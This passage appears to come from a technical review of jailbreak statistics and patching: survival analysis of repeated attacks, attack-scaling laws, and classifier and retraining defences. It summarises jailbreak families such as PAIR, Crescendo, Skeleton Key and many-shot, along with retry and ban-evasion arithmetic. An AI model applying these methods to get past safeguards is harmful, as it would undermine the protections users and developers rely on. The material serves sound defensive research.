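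For any average success rate $m$, the probability of five successes in a row lies between $m^5$ and $m$. Hughes and colleagues measured an average of 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet at temperature 1, so the probability there could be anywhere from 2.1% to 46%. At temperature 0 the average was 51.7%, which gives a range of 3.7% to 51.7%, and the two-peaked pattern puts the probability towards the upper end. The share of prompts that work on, say, more than 90% of reruns would be more useful for estimating how often successes repeat in a row.

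Differences between targets can produce the same ambiguity as differences between prompts. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed an online game from 2023 and 2024 in which players wrote instructions to protect an account guarded by a language model and tried to break into other players' accounts. Only 7.9% of all attacks on other players succeeded, but the five attack texts that the most players later copied beat between 44% and 79% of the players who received them. Within a week, players reused 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten their own defence and 0.7% of those that had failed, so a widely copied text had usually already worked.

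A text that works on 61% of targets might work on the same 61% every time, or it might have a 61% chance of working on each target. Chen and colleagues counted only the first time each player received a text, which leaves both possibilities open. The same problem arises when a company serves two versions of a model at once, as Cursor does with Composer. If a jailbreak always works on one version and never on the other, the average across all users won't match the success rate on either version.

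### Telling a patch from bad luck

When a jailbreak stops working, the user sees only a run of failures. If the prompt's reliability was $r$ and nothing has changed, the probability of $n$ failures in a row is

$$(1-r)^n$$

A prompt that works 30% of the time has a 5.8% chance of failing eight times in a row and a 4.0% chance of failing nine times in a row. If the cutoff is 5%, chance becomes an unlikely explanation only after nine straight failures. That number depends heavily on how reliable the prompt was to begin with.

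| Reliability before the failures began | Straight failures needed for chance to fall below 5% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2 |
| 46% | 5 |
| 30% | 9 |
| 15% | 19 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Most reports that a jailbreak has "been patched" are probably based on far fewer attempts than this. A prompt with the reliability that Hughes and colleagues found on Gemini Pro would fail twice in a row 72% of the time even without a patch.

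The calculation assumes that the user knows the prompt's reliability, but users rarely do. In the invented example from the first section, a prompt worked on three of ten tries, then failed on all ten tries after a classifier update. If its reliability were known to be 30%, ten straight failures would have a probability of 2.8%. But three successes in ten tries are weak evidence that the reliability is 30%. A fairer test is to calculate the probability that all three successes would fall in the first ten of the twenty tries if their order were random. That probability is 10.5%, so the user could not rule out bad luck, even though the developer had changed something. The probability would drop below 5% after 16 straight failures, or after 12 if the user had first seen six successes in 20 tries.

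The success that revealed a jailbreak should not count towards its reliability. The user noticed the prompt because it worked, so including that attempt guarantees at least one success in the record. If someone finds a working prompt and it fails on the next try, the record should show zero successes in one attempt, rather than one in two.

Choosing when to start counting failures can mislead in the same way. A person who keeps sending a prompt that works 30% of the time will eventually see nine failures in a row, after about 79 tries on average, even if the developer never changes the system. Nine straight failures are much stronger evidence of a change if the count starts on a date fixed in advance, such as the day a company announces an update.

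A single failure is sometimes enough to show that something has changed. Suppose the service shows which safeguard stopped a request, and a classifier that reads only the input now blocks a prompt it used to let through. If that classifier runs without randomness, either someone has changed it or its threshold, or the input is different, for instance because a memory feature has added text to it. A refusal written by the model is much weaker evidence of a change, because it may be due to chance.

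A long run of failures doesn't show why the prompt fails, either. The cause may be a restriction on that user's account rather than a patch. The test also works only if every attempt starts a new chat.

The same arithmetic applies when developers check a fix. If a prompt worked 30% of the time before a patch, nine failures in a row afterwards are strong evidence that the rate has fallen. But a prompt that still works 5% of the time would also fail nine times in a row 63% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that a prompt now works less than 1% of the time, a developer needs 299 fresh attempts without a success. The judge must also be very accurate. If it wrongly labels even 1% of harmless answers as harmful, it will flag at least one of 299 answers about 95% of the time even when the fix is perfect, so someone has to read the answers it flags.

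## How many tries a model withstands before it first gives way

The calculations so far start from a prompt that has already worked. Before that first success, an attacker doesn't know how many tries it will take, or whether any will work. Medical statisticians face the same problem when they study how long patients live after a treatment. Their method, survival analysis, also works for jailbreaks if we count tries instead of months and record the first harmful answer instead of a death.

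### Survival, hazard and unfinished records

Let $T$ be the number of the try on which a request first gets a harmful answer. The survival curve is the probability that this has not happened after $t$ tries:

$$S(t)=P(T>t)$$

The hazard is the probability that it happens on try $t$, given that it has not happened before:

$$h(t)=P(T=t \mid T\ge t)=\frac{S(t-1)-S(t)}{S(t-1)}$$

Testers usually stop before every request has succeeded. For the requests that are left, they know only that $T$ is larger than the number of tries they made. Statisticians call such records censored. Dropping them would make the model look weaker than it is, because these are the requests it resisted. The Kaplan–Meier estimate keeps each record for as long as it lasted:

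$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of requests that have not yet succeeded and that the tester sends for the $i$-th time, and $d_i$ is the number of these that succeed on that try.

Suppose a tester sends each of ten requests up to five times, but a crash stops the testing of two requests after two tries, before the model has answered either one.

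| Try | Requests sent | First successes | Hazard | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.80 × 0.875 = 0.70 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.56 × 0.75 = 0.42 |

Five of the ten requests never succeeded, so survival is 50% by a plain count. Leaving out the two interrupted requests gives three out of eight, or 37.5%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which includes those two requests only for the tries they completed, is 42%. A single success makes the hazard jump between 0 and 0.25 on the last two tries, so a peak in a hazard curve from a small test means very little.

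### Ten tries on three small models

*Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) applied this method to three open-weight models with 3 to 4 billion weights, run on a laptop. Topol used 60 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, with 20 each on misinformation, illegal activities and general harm. Each request was sent word for word, without a jailbreak, until it succeeded or had failed ten times. Topol describes these as single-turn attacks, so each try presumably began a new conversation.

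A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged the answers. An answer counted as harmful if it fulfilled the request, or if it refused the overall goal but gave specific steps towards it.

| Model | Requests that succeeded within ten tries | Survival after 5 tries | Survival after 10 tries | Reported median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 52% | 0.57 | 0.48 | 2 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 10% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 2 |
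| Qwen3 (4B) | 7% | 0.97 | 0.93 | 6 |

Every request either succeeded or got all ten tries, so survival here is the share of requests still unanswered. Phi-3 was clearly the weakest. Under a log-rank test, the standard way to compare survival curves, a gap as large as the one between Phi-3 and either other model would arise by chance with a probability below 0.0001. The test showed no clear difference between Llama and Qwen ($p$ = 0.48).

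The median times are misleading. A median survival time is the try by which half of all requests have succeeded, and Llama and Qwen never reached that point, so the reported figures must describe only the requests that succeeded. In Llama's misinformation category, for example, one request out of 20 succeeded, and Topol's median of 7 can only be the try on which it did. For Phi-3, survival was still 0.57 after five tries and fell below one half later, so its true median lies between the sixth and tenth try, not at the second.

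The low rates for Llama and Qwen may come entirely from the judge flagging harmless answers as harmful. A judge that did this for 1% of harmless answers would produce a success rate of about 10% over ten tries, the same as Llama's, even if every answer were harmless. In a separate check on 749 answers, the judge disagreed with human labels on 17.1% and was inconclusive on another 6.4%. Topol does not report how many of these disagreements were false alarms and how many were misses.

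### Whether repetition wears a model down

Phi-3's hazard was highest in the early tries and then fell. Topol interprets the first six tries as a "vulnerability window" in which the model's guardrails weaken, and suggests monitoring more closely or resetting the conversation then.

When the model's weights are fixed and each try starts a new conversation, earlier tries don't affect later ones. Each request therefore has a constant hazard, meaning that its chance of succeeding is the same on the fifth try as on the first. Resetting the conversation would change nothing, because every try already starts from a clean one. But some requests are easier than others. The easy ones succeed early and leave the test, so the remaining requests are harder on average and the hazard for the whole group falls.

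The Phi-3 results fit this explanation. The first five tries succeeded on 26 of 60 requests (43%), and the next five succeeded on only 5 of the remaining 34 (15%). A gap that large would arise by chance less than about once in a hundred such tests. Survival fell from 0.57 after five tries to 0.48 after ten. If all requests had shared one constant hazard, it would have fallen to 0.57 × 0.57, or 0.32.

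A simple mix, in which 54% of the requests work on 28% of tries and the other 46% never work, reproduces both survival values. In this mix, the hazard for the whole set falls from 15% on the first try to under 2% on the tenth, although no request's own chance changes. Real requests must vary more than this, and some of that variation shows up between categories. After five tries, 15 of the 20 misinformation requests had succeeded on Phi-3, compared with 4 of the 20 about illegal activities.

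Medical statisticians call this kind of hidden difference frailty. *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* gives the example of a trial in which an undiscovered gene splits the untreated patients into two equal groups, with constant hazards of 0.5 and 0.1. A researcher who doesn't know about the gene sees a single hazard that falls from 0.3 towards 0.1, as though the survivors were recovering. *Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data* describes the same effect, in which average risk among survivors falls because people at lower risk live longer.

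A tester can check for frailty by continuing to send each request after its first success and comparing its success rate in early and late tries. If the rate for each request stays the same while the hazard for the whole set falls, the fall comes from the mix of easier and harder requests. Topol stopped each request at its first success, so the published data do not allow this check. The data also don't show whether some tries shared a conversation. If they did, earlier refusals would have made later ones more likely, and the hazard would have fallen for that reason instead.

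The hazard for a single goal, meaning the chance that the next try succeeds if all earlier ones failed, can change when the tries differ. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) counts successive attack strategies against AI agents rather than repeats of one prompt, so the hazard may be higher on the fifth try than on the fourth because the fifth strategy is better. The study also gives each harmful goal its own baseline hazard before estimating the effect of the attack's language, so a mix of easy and hard goals does not distort the comparison between languages.

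### How success grows with more tries

For one request with success chance $p$, the probability of no success in $N$ tries is $(1-p)^N$, which shrinks exponentially. The average over easy and hard requests shrinks much more slowly. Microsoft's model, which represents the differences between requests with a Beta distribution, gives an exact survival formula, and the hazard follows from it:

$$h(t)=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta+t-1}$$

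Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the two parameters of the distribution. The hazard falls with every try because $t$ appears only in the denominator. With $\alpha=0.25$ and $\beta=0.9$, it drops from 22% on the first try to 2.5% on the tenth, and the formula reproduces Phi-3's survival values of 0.57 and 0.48. For large $N$, the survival curve approaches a power law:

$$S(N)\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

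where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With $\alpha=0.25$, the share of unanswered requests halves each time the number of tries grows sixteenfold.

The earlier mix of two groups fits Phi-3's ten tries as well as the Beta version does, but their forecasts differ widely. The two-group version predicts that 54% of requests will have succeeded after 100 tries, and the Beta version predicts 72%. Both imply that the average number of tries before a first success is infinite, the two-group version because some requests never succeed and the Beta version because the hardest ones take so long. The share of requests that still haven't succeeded after a stated number of tries is therefore a better measure of how much a model withstands than the average number of tries.

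Hughes and colleagues, whose attack sends thousands of randomly altered versions of each request, found a similar pattern on commercial models in 2024. They fitted the attack success rate (ASR) after $N$ versions with

$$-\log(\text{ASR})=aN^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate rose from 41% after 100 versions to 78% after 10,000. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 versions predicted the text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, although it consistently came out too low for the models that were easiest to break. To draw these curves, the researchers resampled each request's tries in random order. The curves therefore cannot show whether a model weakens under repeated attack, because any such trend would disappear in the shuffling.

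The researchers also sent each unaltered request 500 times at temperature 1. For the strongest model from each of three companies, 500 altered versions succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as 500 plain repeats. Their figures imply that plain repetition worked on roughly 3% to 19% of requests, depending on the model.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the power law to having enough requests with success chances very close to zero. These few hard requests keep the overall failure rate up long after the easy ones have succeeded. Llama 3 8B did not follow a power law in the same data because the attack succeeded on every request within the allowed number of tries, leaving no group of very hard requests. Requests that are hard to break on one model also tend to be hard on others. When Hughes and colleagues ranked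 requests by the number of versions needed to break them, the rank correlation between most pairs of models was 0.6 to 0.8.

Because the curves have different slopes, an attack that succeeds less often than another on the first try can succeed more often after several. In Microsoft's tests on GPT-4.1 mini, random alterations did worse than another attack on a single try but better by the fifteenth. Microsoft's method used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 points according to the paper's abstract and 1.25 according to its introduction. A simpler baseline was off by 12.04 points.

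### Power law or exponential

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong enough attack changes the shape of the curve. If $P$ is the probability that one answer to a randomly chosen request is safe, the share of requests with no success after $k$ tries is $E[P^k]$. For large $k$ they derive

$$E[P^k]\approx C\,k^{-\nu}e^{-\mu k}$$

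where $e^{-\mu}$ is the highest value that $P$ can take. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, that highest value is 1, $\mu$ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the safest request has a real chance of failing on each try, the exponential term takes over.

Without an attack, Llama 3.2 3B gave safe answers to most requests almost every time. When Halder and colleagues added text optimised to break the model, the highest probability of a safe answer to any request fell to about 0.9. At that rate, the model would stay safe through 50 tries on fewer than 1% of requests. In the Kempner Institute's account of the work, they report that a stronger OpenAI model still followed the power law under attack. They conclude that the shape of the curve depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

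*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both shapes, based on tests of open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion weights. A true power law has a fixed exponent, but the exponent Biroli measured rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 at several hundred. Biroli attributes the later exponential drop to the length of the test list. With a list of 400 requests, once the attack has broken all but the hardest, the survival curve is just that request's own exponential curve. A longer list would probably contain a harder request and delay the drop.

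Biroli's explanation may also apply to Halder and colleagues' result, since their lists were finite too. Judging errors are another possible cause. If a judge wrongly flags a few percent of safe answers, every request appears to have at least that chance of success on each try, and the curve becomes exponential even if the model never gives an unsafe answer. Halder and colleagues used Mistral 7B as their judge. Topol tried a model of the same family and size, without extra training for the task, and rejected it because it made too many mistakes.

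Biroli had people check 500 answers from one Qwen model. They found that only 14% of the answers flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter judge. His statistical model, fitted to the first 100 tries, predicted survival well up to 10,000 tries under either judge, but the success rates depended heavily on the judge. He also kept the requests that never succeeded as censored records. Dropping them made Llama 3.1 8B look noticeably easier to break.

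### Plain requests asked a hundred times

Nguyen and colleagues found that the measured success rate depends heavily on both the number of tries and the judge. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, with no translation, rewording or other jailbreak. When the model answered each request once, none of their three judges counted any successes. When it answered each request 100 times at temperature 0.8, the default in the software they used, a check for refusal phrases counted 100% of the requests as successes, a trained classifier counted 80%, and a stricter language-model judge counted 50%.

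Some of the answers behind the 100% figure were incoherent. The stricter judge's 50% figure could also be inflated, because with 100 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flags 0.7% of answers as harmful would count about half the requests as successes even if no answer were harmful. One of the researchers read the answers and estimated that about 42% of the requests had succeeded at least once. This reading was informal and had no fixed criteria, but it agreed closely with the stricter judge, so most of that judge's successes were probably real.

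Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers unlikely without ruling them out. This fits their result, but they present it as a hypothesis because they tested only one old model this way. If they are right, a single refusal from a model with no other safeguards is weak evidence that the model will refuse the same request 100 times.

### When a ban can come first

None of these experiments let a company close the tester's account, but on a commercial service a long series of failures may end in a ban before the first success. Statisticians call this a competing event. As an illustration, suppose each try succeeds with probability $p$ and each failed try leads to a ban with probability $b$. The probability that a success ever comes before the ban is

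$$\frac{p}{p+b(1-p)}$$

With a 1% chance of success per try and no bans, a user has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 tries and will almost certainly succeed if they keep trying. If each failure carries a 5% risk of a ban, the chance of ever succeeding falls to 17%. With the same ban risk, a request that works once in a thousand tries has a 2% chance of ever succeeding.

If the tester treats banned accounts as censored, the ordinary Kaplan–Meier method overestimates how many users succeed. It would still estimate a 63% chance of success within 100 tries, because it estimates what would happen if nobody were banned. To measure how many users actually succeed, the tester has to count bans as a separate outcome.

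The formula is too simple in at least two ways. The risk of a ban probably rises with each try, because monitoring across requests has more evidence to use, so a real service may stop a long series of attempts more effectively than a constant $b$ suggests. But someone who can open five accounts would have a 60% chance of success in the first example, so how well bans protect a model also depends on how hard it is to get another account.

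### Guarded frontier systems

Topol, Biroli, and Nguyen and colleagues tested small models with no separate classifiers around them. Biroli notes that he lacked the computing budget to repeat his experiments on frontier models. The success rates are therefore weak evidence about the leading commercial systems of 2026.

The curve may also have a different shape if a deterministic input classifier screens requests. Once the classifier blocks a request, repeating that request has no chance of success. The survival curve could fall over the first few tries, as the requests that passed the classifier succeeded, and then stay flat. A power law fitted to the early tries would wrongly predict further successes.

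Tests would also need to be much larger. If a guarded system gave a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries on every request, a test of Topol's size, with at most 600 tries per model, would produce no harmful answers about 94% of the time. Expert testers of guarded systems also change their approach after each failure, and companies usually report the testers' effort in hours instead of the number of identical tries.

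## How a fix is built from one bypass and how far it reaches

After a jailbreak succeeds, the developer can easily block that exact prompt, but a user who changes a few words may get through again. A useful patch also has to stop variants that nobody has sent yet, without blocking harmless requests that look similar. Researchers mostly try to do this by turning the observed jailbreak into hundreds or thousands of examples and training a classifier on them.

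### The patch cycle at one company

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), by Ming, Chen and colleagues, describes the whole cycle at Sangfor Technologies, a Shenzhen security company where some of them work. Sangfor sells a small classifier that reads the prompts and answers in its customers' chat systems.

The cycle starts when somebody notices a failure. Sangfor's security team learns of new jailbreak techniques from customers, its own testers, research papers and online forums. A new kind of harmful content is harder to spot because the wording looks ordinary. To find it, the software measures how much each conversation differs in meaning from the ten most similar training examples. It alerts the team only when at least 30 conversations that differ widely from those examples form a cluster.

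A person then decides whether the alert shows a real threat, a harmless change in what customers ask about, or noise. For a real threat, the team writes a description and collects at least 30 examples. This takes about two hours and is nearly all the human work in the cycle. Ming and colleagues keep this step partly because attackers could otherwise feed the system false examples.

Next, language models work out the rules of the disguise from the examples and apply them to requests that Sangfor has already labelled harmful or harmless. Each rewritten request keeps its label. About half of the roughly 4,000 new examples are harmless, so the classifier learns not to block a prompt just because it uses the disguise.

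The harmless examples matter a great deal. On Sangfor's test of role-play prompts, the original classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful prompts but also blocked 66.9% of the harmless ones. The role-play update cut that false positive rate to 1.7% and left detection almost unchanged, so in this case the patch mainly fixed overblocking.

The system then sends malformed or mislabelled new examples back for rewriting and runs the current classifier eight times on each of the rest. It keeps every example that the classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, but only some of the easy ones.

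For each update, the system trains a new classifier from the same base model on all the examples kept so far, so the team can discard a bad update without side effects. It scores the result with a measure called F1:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of harmful prompts caught, $FN$ the number missed and $FP$ the number of harmless prompts blocked. The new version goes live if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90, the system goes back to generating new examples, and a score in between leads to another round of training. After a second failure, a person takes over.

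A full cycle takes 16 hours, or 24 with the extra training, compared with 40 to 90 hours when the team did the work by hand. The count starts when the team begins to confirm the threat, so it excludes any time the threat went unnoticed. Between April and June 2026, the system closed 14 of 15 threats. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples were weak in that language too.

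Ming and colleagues scored every version of the classifier on every threat, including threats it had not yet been trained on, and found that a patch for one threat protects little against others.

| Threat | F1 of the original classifier | F1 after updates for other threats only | F1 after its own update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
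| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Five updates for other threats raised the classifier's score on mathematical disguises by 11 points, and the update aimed at those disguises raised it by another 28. The patches generalized better to other attacks that used the same technique. Ming and colleagues rebuilt three published attacks, one for each disguise they had patched, and kept them out of training. Scores on these attacks rose from 71–82 with the original classifier to 92–97 with the last version. But the company was testing its own product, and the attackers had not seen the patches.

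### *Rapid Response*

Sangfor's team needs at least 30 examples, but in *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how much a developer could do with one. They built a benchmark from six families of jailbreaks and made an altered version of each to imitate attackers who modify a known method.

| Family | General idea | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second model keeps rewriting the request until it works | Changes to spelling and language |
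| ReNeLLM | The request sits inside another writing task | A different task |
| Skeleton Key | The user asks for a warning in place of a refusal | An additional instruction |
| Many-shot | The prompt contains many examples of the model complying | More examples |
| Crescendo | The conversation leads up to the request over several turns | Encoded messages |
| Cipher | The request is in code | A different code |

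The target models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The researchers placed Llama Guard 2, a classifier that reads only the input, in front of each one. They used one set of 100 harmful requests for training, another for testing the same attacks and a third for testing altered versions of them.

All the tested defences used variants of the observed jailbreaks. To make each variant, a language model summarised the strategy of an observed jailbreak, then wrote a new prompt in the same style for a different harmful goal. The researchers made 1,000 attempts per jailbreak family. Many attempts failed, and some produced harmless requests.

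They compared five ways of using the examples:

- Fine-tuning trained Llama Guard further on the jailbreaks, their variants and an equal number of harmless prompts. The researchers then reset its threshold so that it refused no more often than before.
- A text filter blocked any prompt that matched one of a list of patterns. A language model wrote a pattern for each jailbreak and had up to five tries to make it match the jailbreak without matching any known harmless prompt.
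- An embedding classifier turned each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning and applied a simple statistical rule to them.
- A few-shot guard showed Llama Guard the five most similar known attacks alongside each new prompt, without any training.
- A defence prompt added a short text to the user's message, reminding the target model of its principles.

Fine-tuning worked best. With one observed example per family, it cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on the same attacks (more than 240-fold) and 93.6% on the altered ones (more than 15-fold). The text filter cut the rate more than 15-fold on the same attacks, but it lost much more of its effect on the altered ones than fine-tuning did.

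The variants account for much of this result. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the guard on only repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average across both test sets. With 1,000 variant attempts per family, the rate fell to about 1.3%. The same variants cut the success rate by only about half against the text filter and the embedding classifier, and made little difference against the defence prompt. The number of variants mattered more than the quality of the model that wrote them. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest cut the success rate against the fine-tuned guard by about 40%, though the rate didn't fall steadily as the models got stronger.

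The text filter probably generalises worse than the fine-tuned guard because it matches characters. If an attacker translates, misspells or encodes the words in a pattern, the pattern no longer matches, even though the request means the same. A pattern added for a new variant covers little beyond that variant's wording. The check against harmless prompts also favours narrow patterns, since broad ones would block more of those prompts. The guard starts out as a language model that can already recognise a paraphrase, and training on a thousand variants with different goals and wording teaches it what they have in common.

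### What the benchmark supports

The results show that a developer can use one example of an attack to defend against close variants of it. It is less certain that the patch would hold against people trying to beat it, because Peng and colleagues chose the altered attacks themselves and nobody revised them after seeing the patched guard. They acknowledge that attackers who know how the defence works might design attacks around it.

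An attacker who keeps trying can still succeed at a success rate of 1.3%. If every new version of an attack had that chance, the attacker would need 53 versions for a 50% chance of at least one success, compared with six at 12%. Writing 53 versions by hand is tedious, but the automated attack that Hughes and colleagues studied tried up to 10,000 per request.

The researchers also assumed that the developer can find successful jailbreaks by reviewing the model's answers afterwards, and that this review is too slow or expensive to run before the user sees the answer. They treated a language model's verdicts as correct. In real use, a jailbreak whose answers look harmless to the reviewer would never be used to build a fix.

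The guard had seen an example from each of the six families in the test, so the results don't show how it would perform against a new family. Sangfor's scores suggest that it would improve little there.

The false positive figures may also be too favourable. All five defences refused more harmless prompts than the original system, and fine-tuning added the fewest refusals. But the researchers measured this on WildChat, a collection of real user prompts that also supplied the harmless training examples, and they point out that the guard may have adapted to that collection. The guard also trained on thousands of disguised harmful requests but, unlike Sangfor's system, was not deliberately given harmless requests in the same disguises. It might therefore have learned to block any encoded prompt, and a test on ordinary prompts would barely detect this.

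### Classifiers that keep learning

Attackers' methods also change when nobody is testing a particular patch. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month and never updated missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

They then retrained the detector every week on the labels its previous version had given the new prompts, treating those labels as correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the self-trained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with about 4% for the unchanged one. Retraining on correct labels did no better.

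This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. The researchers built about 3,000 of them from only 76 templates, which they sampled by popularity and combined with different harmful requests. The self-trained detector did poorly on two automated attacks absent from the data, catching only 10% and 14% of the prompts that drew harmful answers. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers do not try to evade the detector.

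A detector that retrains on its own verdicts can reinforce its own errors. When Piet and colleagues started with only one week of labelled data, their self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 98.0% for a version that never retrained.

This problem could be much worse in real traffic. In the test data, about one prompt in six was a jailbreak. If the share in real traffic were one in 10,000, a detector with a 0.1% false positive rate would flag about ten harmless prompts for every jailbreak. Retraining the detector on those labels would make it treat all eleven as attacks. At that rate, a company would probably need people to check the flagged prompts first, as Sangfor does with its alerts.

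To catch new kinds of attack, Piet and colleagues added a monitor that tests any prompt that draws a harmful answer. The monitor replaces the prompt's harmful request with each of ten others, sends the resulting prompts to a test model, and reports a jailbreak if the new answers contain at least five types of harm. It caught 51% of the successful prompts from one of the two automated attacks and 79% of those from the other. Its false positive rate was 1%, ten times the rate in the detector's main result, and the researchers suggest using it to alert analysts rather than to retrain the detector automatically.

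The method used to spot unfamiliar prompts also limits what a classifier can learn. Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard, Yang and colleagues' classifier, which updates itself when a prompt looks unusual. It never updated on either of the two kinds of misinformation because the prompts looked ordinary, and it scored only 18.8 on misinformation about territory. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that searches for new jailbreak datasets and papers, for example every week or month, instead of depending on live traffic. The system can learn about an attack before anyone tries it on the service, but only if somebody has published it.

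### Changing what a classifier can read

More training examples don't fix some failures, because the classifier never receives the information it needs. Anthropic's earlier design had trouble with disguised answers because it checked each answer without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a second weakness, in which attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through a longer text. Anthropic replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single classifier that checks the whole exchange.

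The new classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair, so the researchers added a first check that uses less. In the final version, a probe (a simple calculation on the protected model's internal signals) screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The researchers paid testers to try to make each version answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They called a jailbreak high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

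| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Testers' queries | Running cost relative to the old design | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Classifier that reads the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version, with the probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

This is a harder test than those by Peng and Ming and their colleagues, because the testers could respond to each failure. None of them found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. A universal jailbreak here is one that gets all eight questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Expert testers outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, though they needed considerable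 effort and automated tools.

The final version's saving in compute is much clearer than its other improvements. Its lower rate of high-risk jailbreaks could still be luck. At the old design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. Most of the drop in refusals also came before the redesign. Anthropic's researchers compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the first version in 2025, but their own rebuild of the old design had a rate of only 0.073%.

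A jailbreak that gets past a classifier can make the answers worse. When the researchers put multiple-choice science questions to Claude Opus 4 using two attacks that split up the request and disguise the answer, accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. A patch that forces attackers into more elaborate disguises may therefore make the remaining jailbreaks less useful. The gap between the two attacks suggests that others could reduce accuracy less.

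### Retraining the model itself

A developer can also train the model to refuse the jailbreak. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for harmful requests that a model refused when asked directly but answered inside a jailbreak. They then trained the model to respond to the jailbreak version with the same refusal it had given to the direct request. This took only 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model.

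On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the training cut the attack success rate on one test from 67.8% to 2.9%. The test mixed jailbreak types from training with new ones, so 2.9% is not the rate for unseen attacks alone. The retrained model also refused many more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, answering only 75.5% of them. With a gentler method, which trained the model's internal signals to match those for the plain request, it answered 88.3%. But attacks on that version still succeeded 38.1% of the time on average across two tests, compared with 5.7% for the stronger method. Both figures for harmless requests come from 191 prompts chosen to look harmful, so they are weak evidence of how the models handle ordinary use. Irpan and colleagues also left out the harmless examples that developers usually add to prevent overrefusal.

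Retraining can also change which attacks people use. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, trained an attacking model and a defending model in turn. The attacker learned strategies from jailbreak papers and practised on a model hardened with a published defence. Its success rate reached 73% on that model and 57% on another hardened model it had not practised on. The researchers then trained the defender to refuse the successful attacks.

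Role-play and fiction made up about 25% of the successful strategies in the first round, the largest share, but less than 5% in the second, when neutral technical language and indirect questions became the main strategies. The defender eventually cut the attacker's success rate to 7%. Because the defender always trained after the attacker, that rate presumably reflects an attacker that had not yet responded to the last patch.

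A model may not need training examples of a jailbreak to resist it. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects certain attention heads (parts of a model that relate words to each other) and adjusts their strength. When the researchers trained it only on plain harmful requests, it rejected 96.44% of attacks on average, compared with 96.58% when they also trained it on two types of jailbreak. It let through 98.52% of harmless requests in one test but refused 10.32% in a test of overrefusal. The similar rejection rates suggest that the model already detects harm in many disguised requests, and that the defence can use this. A new disguise that prevents the model from detecting the harmful meaning would presumably still get through.

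### Where to put the fix

Choosing where to put a fix means trading off speed, reach and side effects. Peng and colleagues did not time their defences, so the speeds below for text filters and added instructions are judgements based on what each requires.

| Where the fix goes | Speed | Reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter | Probably minutes to hours, with no training | Good on the observed attack, much weaker when the wording changes | Blocks harmless text that matches a pattern |
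| Instruction added to the model's input | Probably minutes to hours, with no training | Lower success rates, but little gain from more variants | Can lead the model to refuse harmless requests |
| Separate classifier | 16 to 24 hours at Sangfor | Good on altered versions of known attacks, weak on new types | False positives, which depend on the threshold and the harmless training examples |
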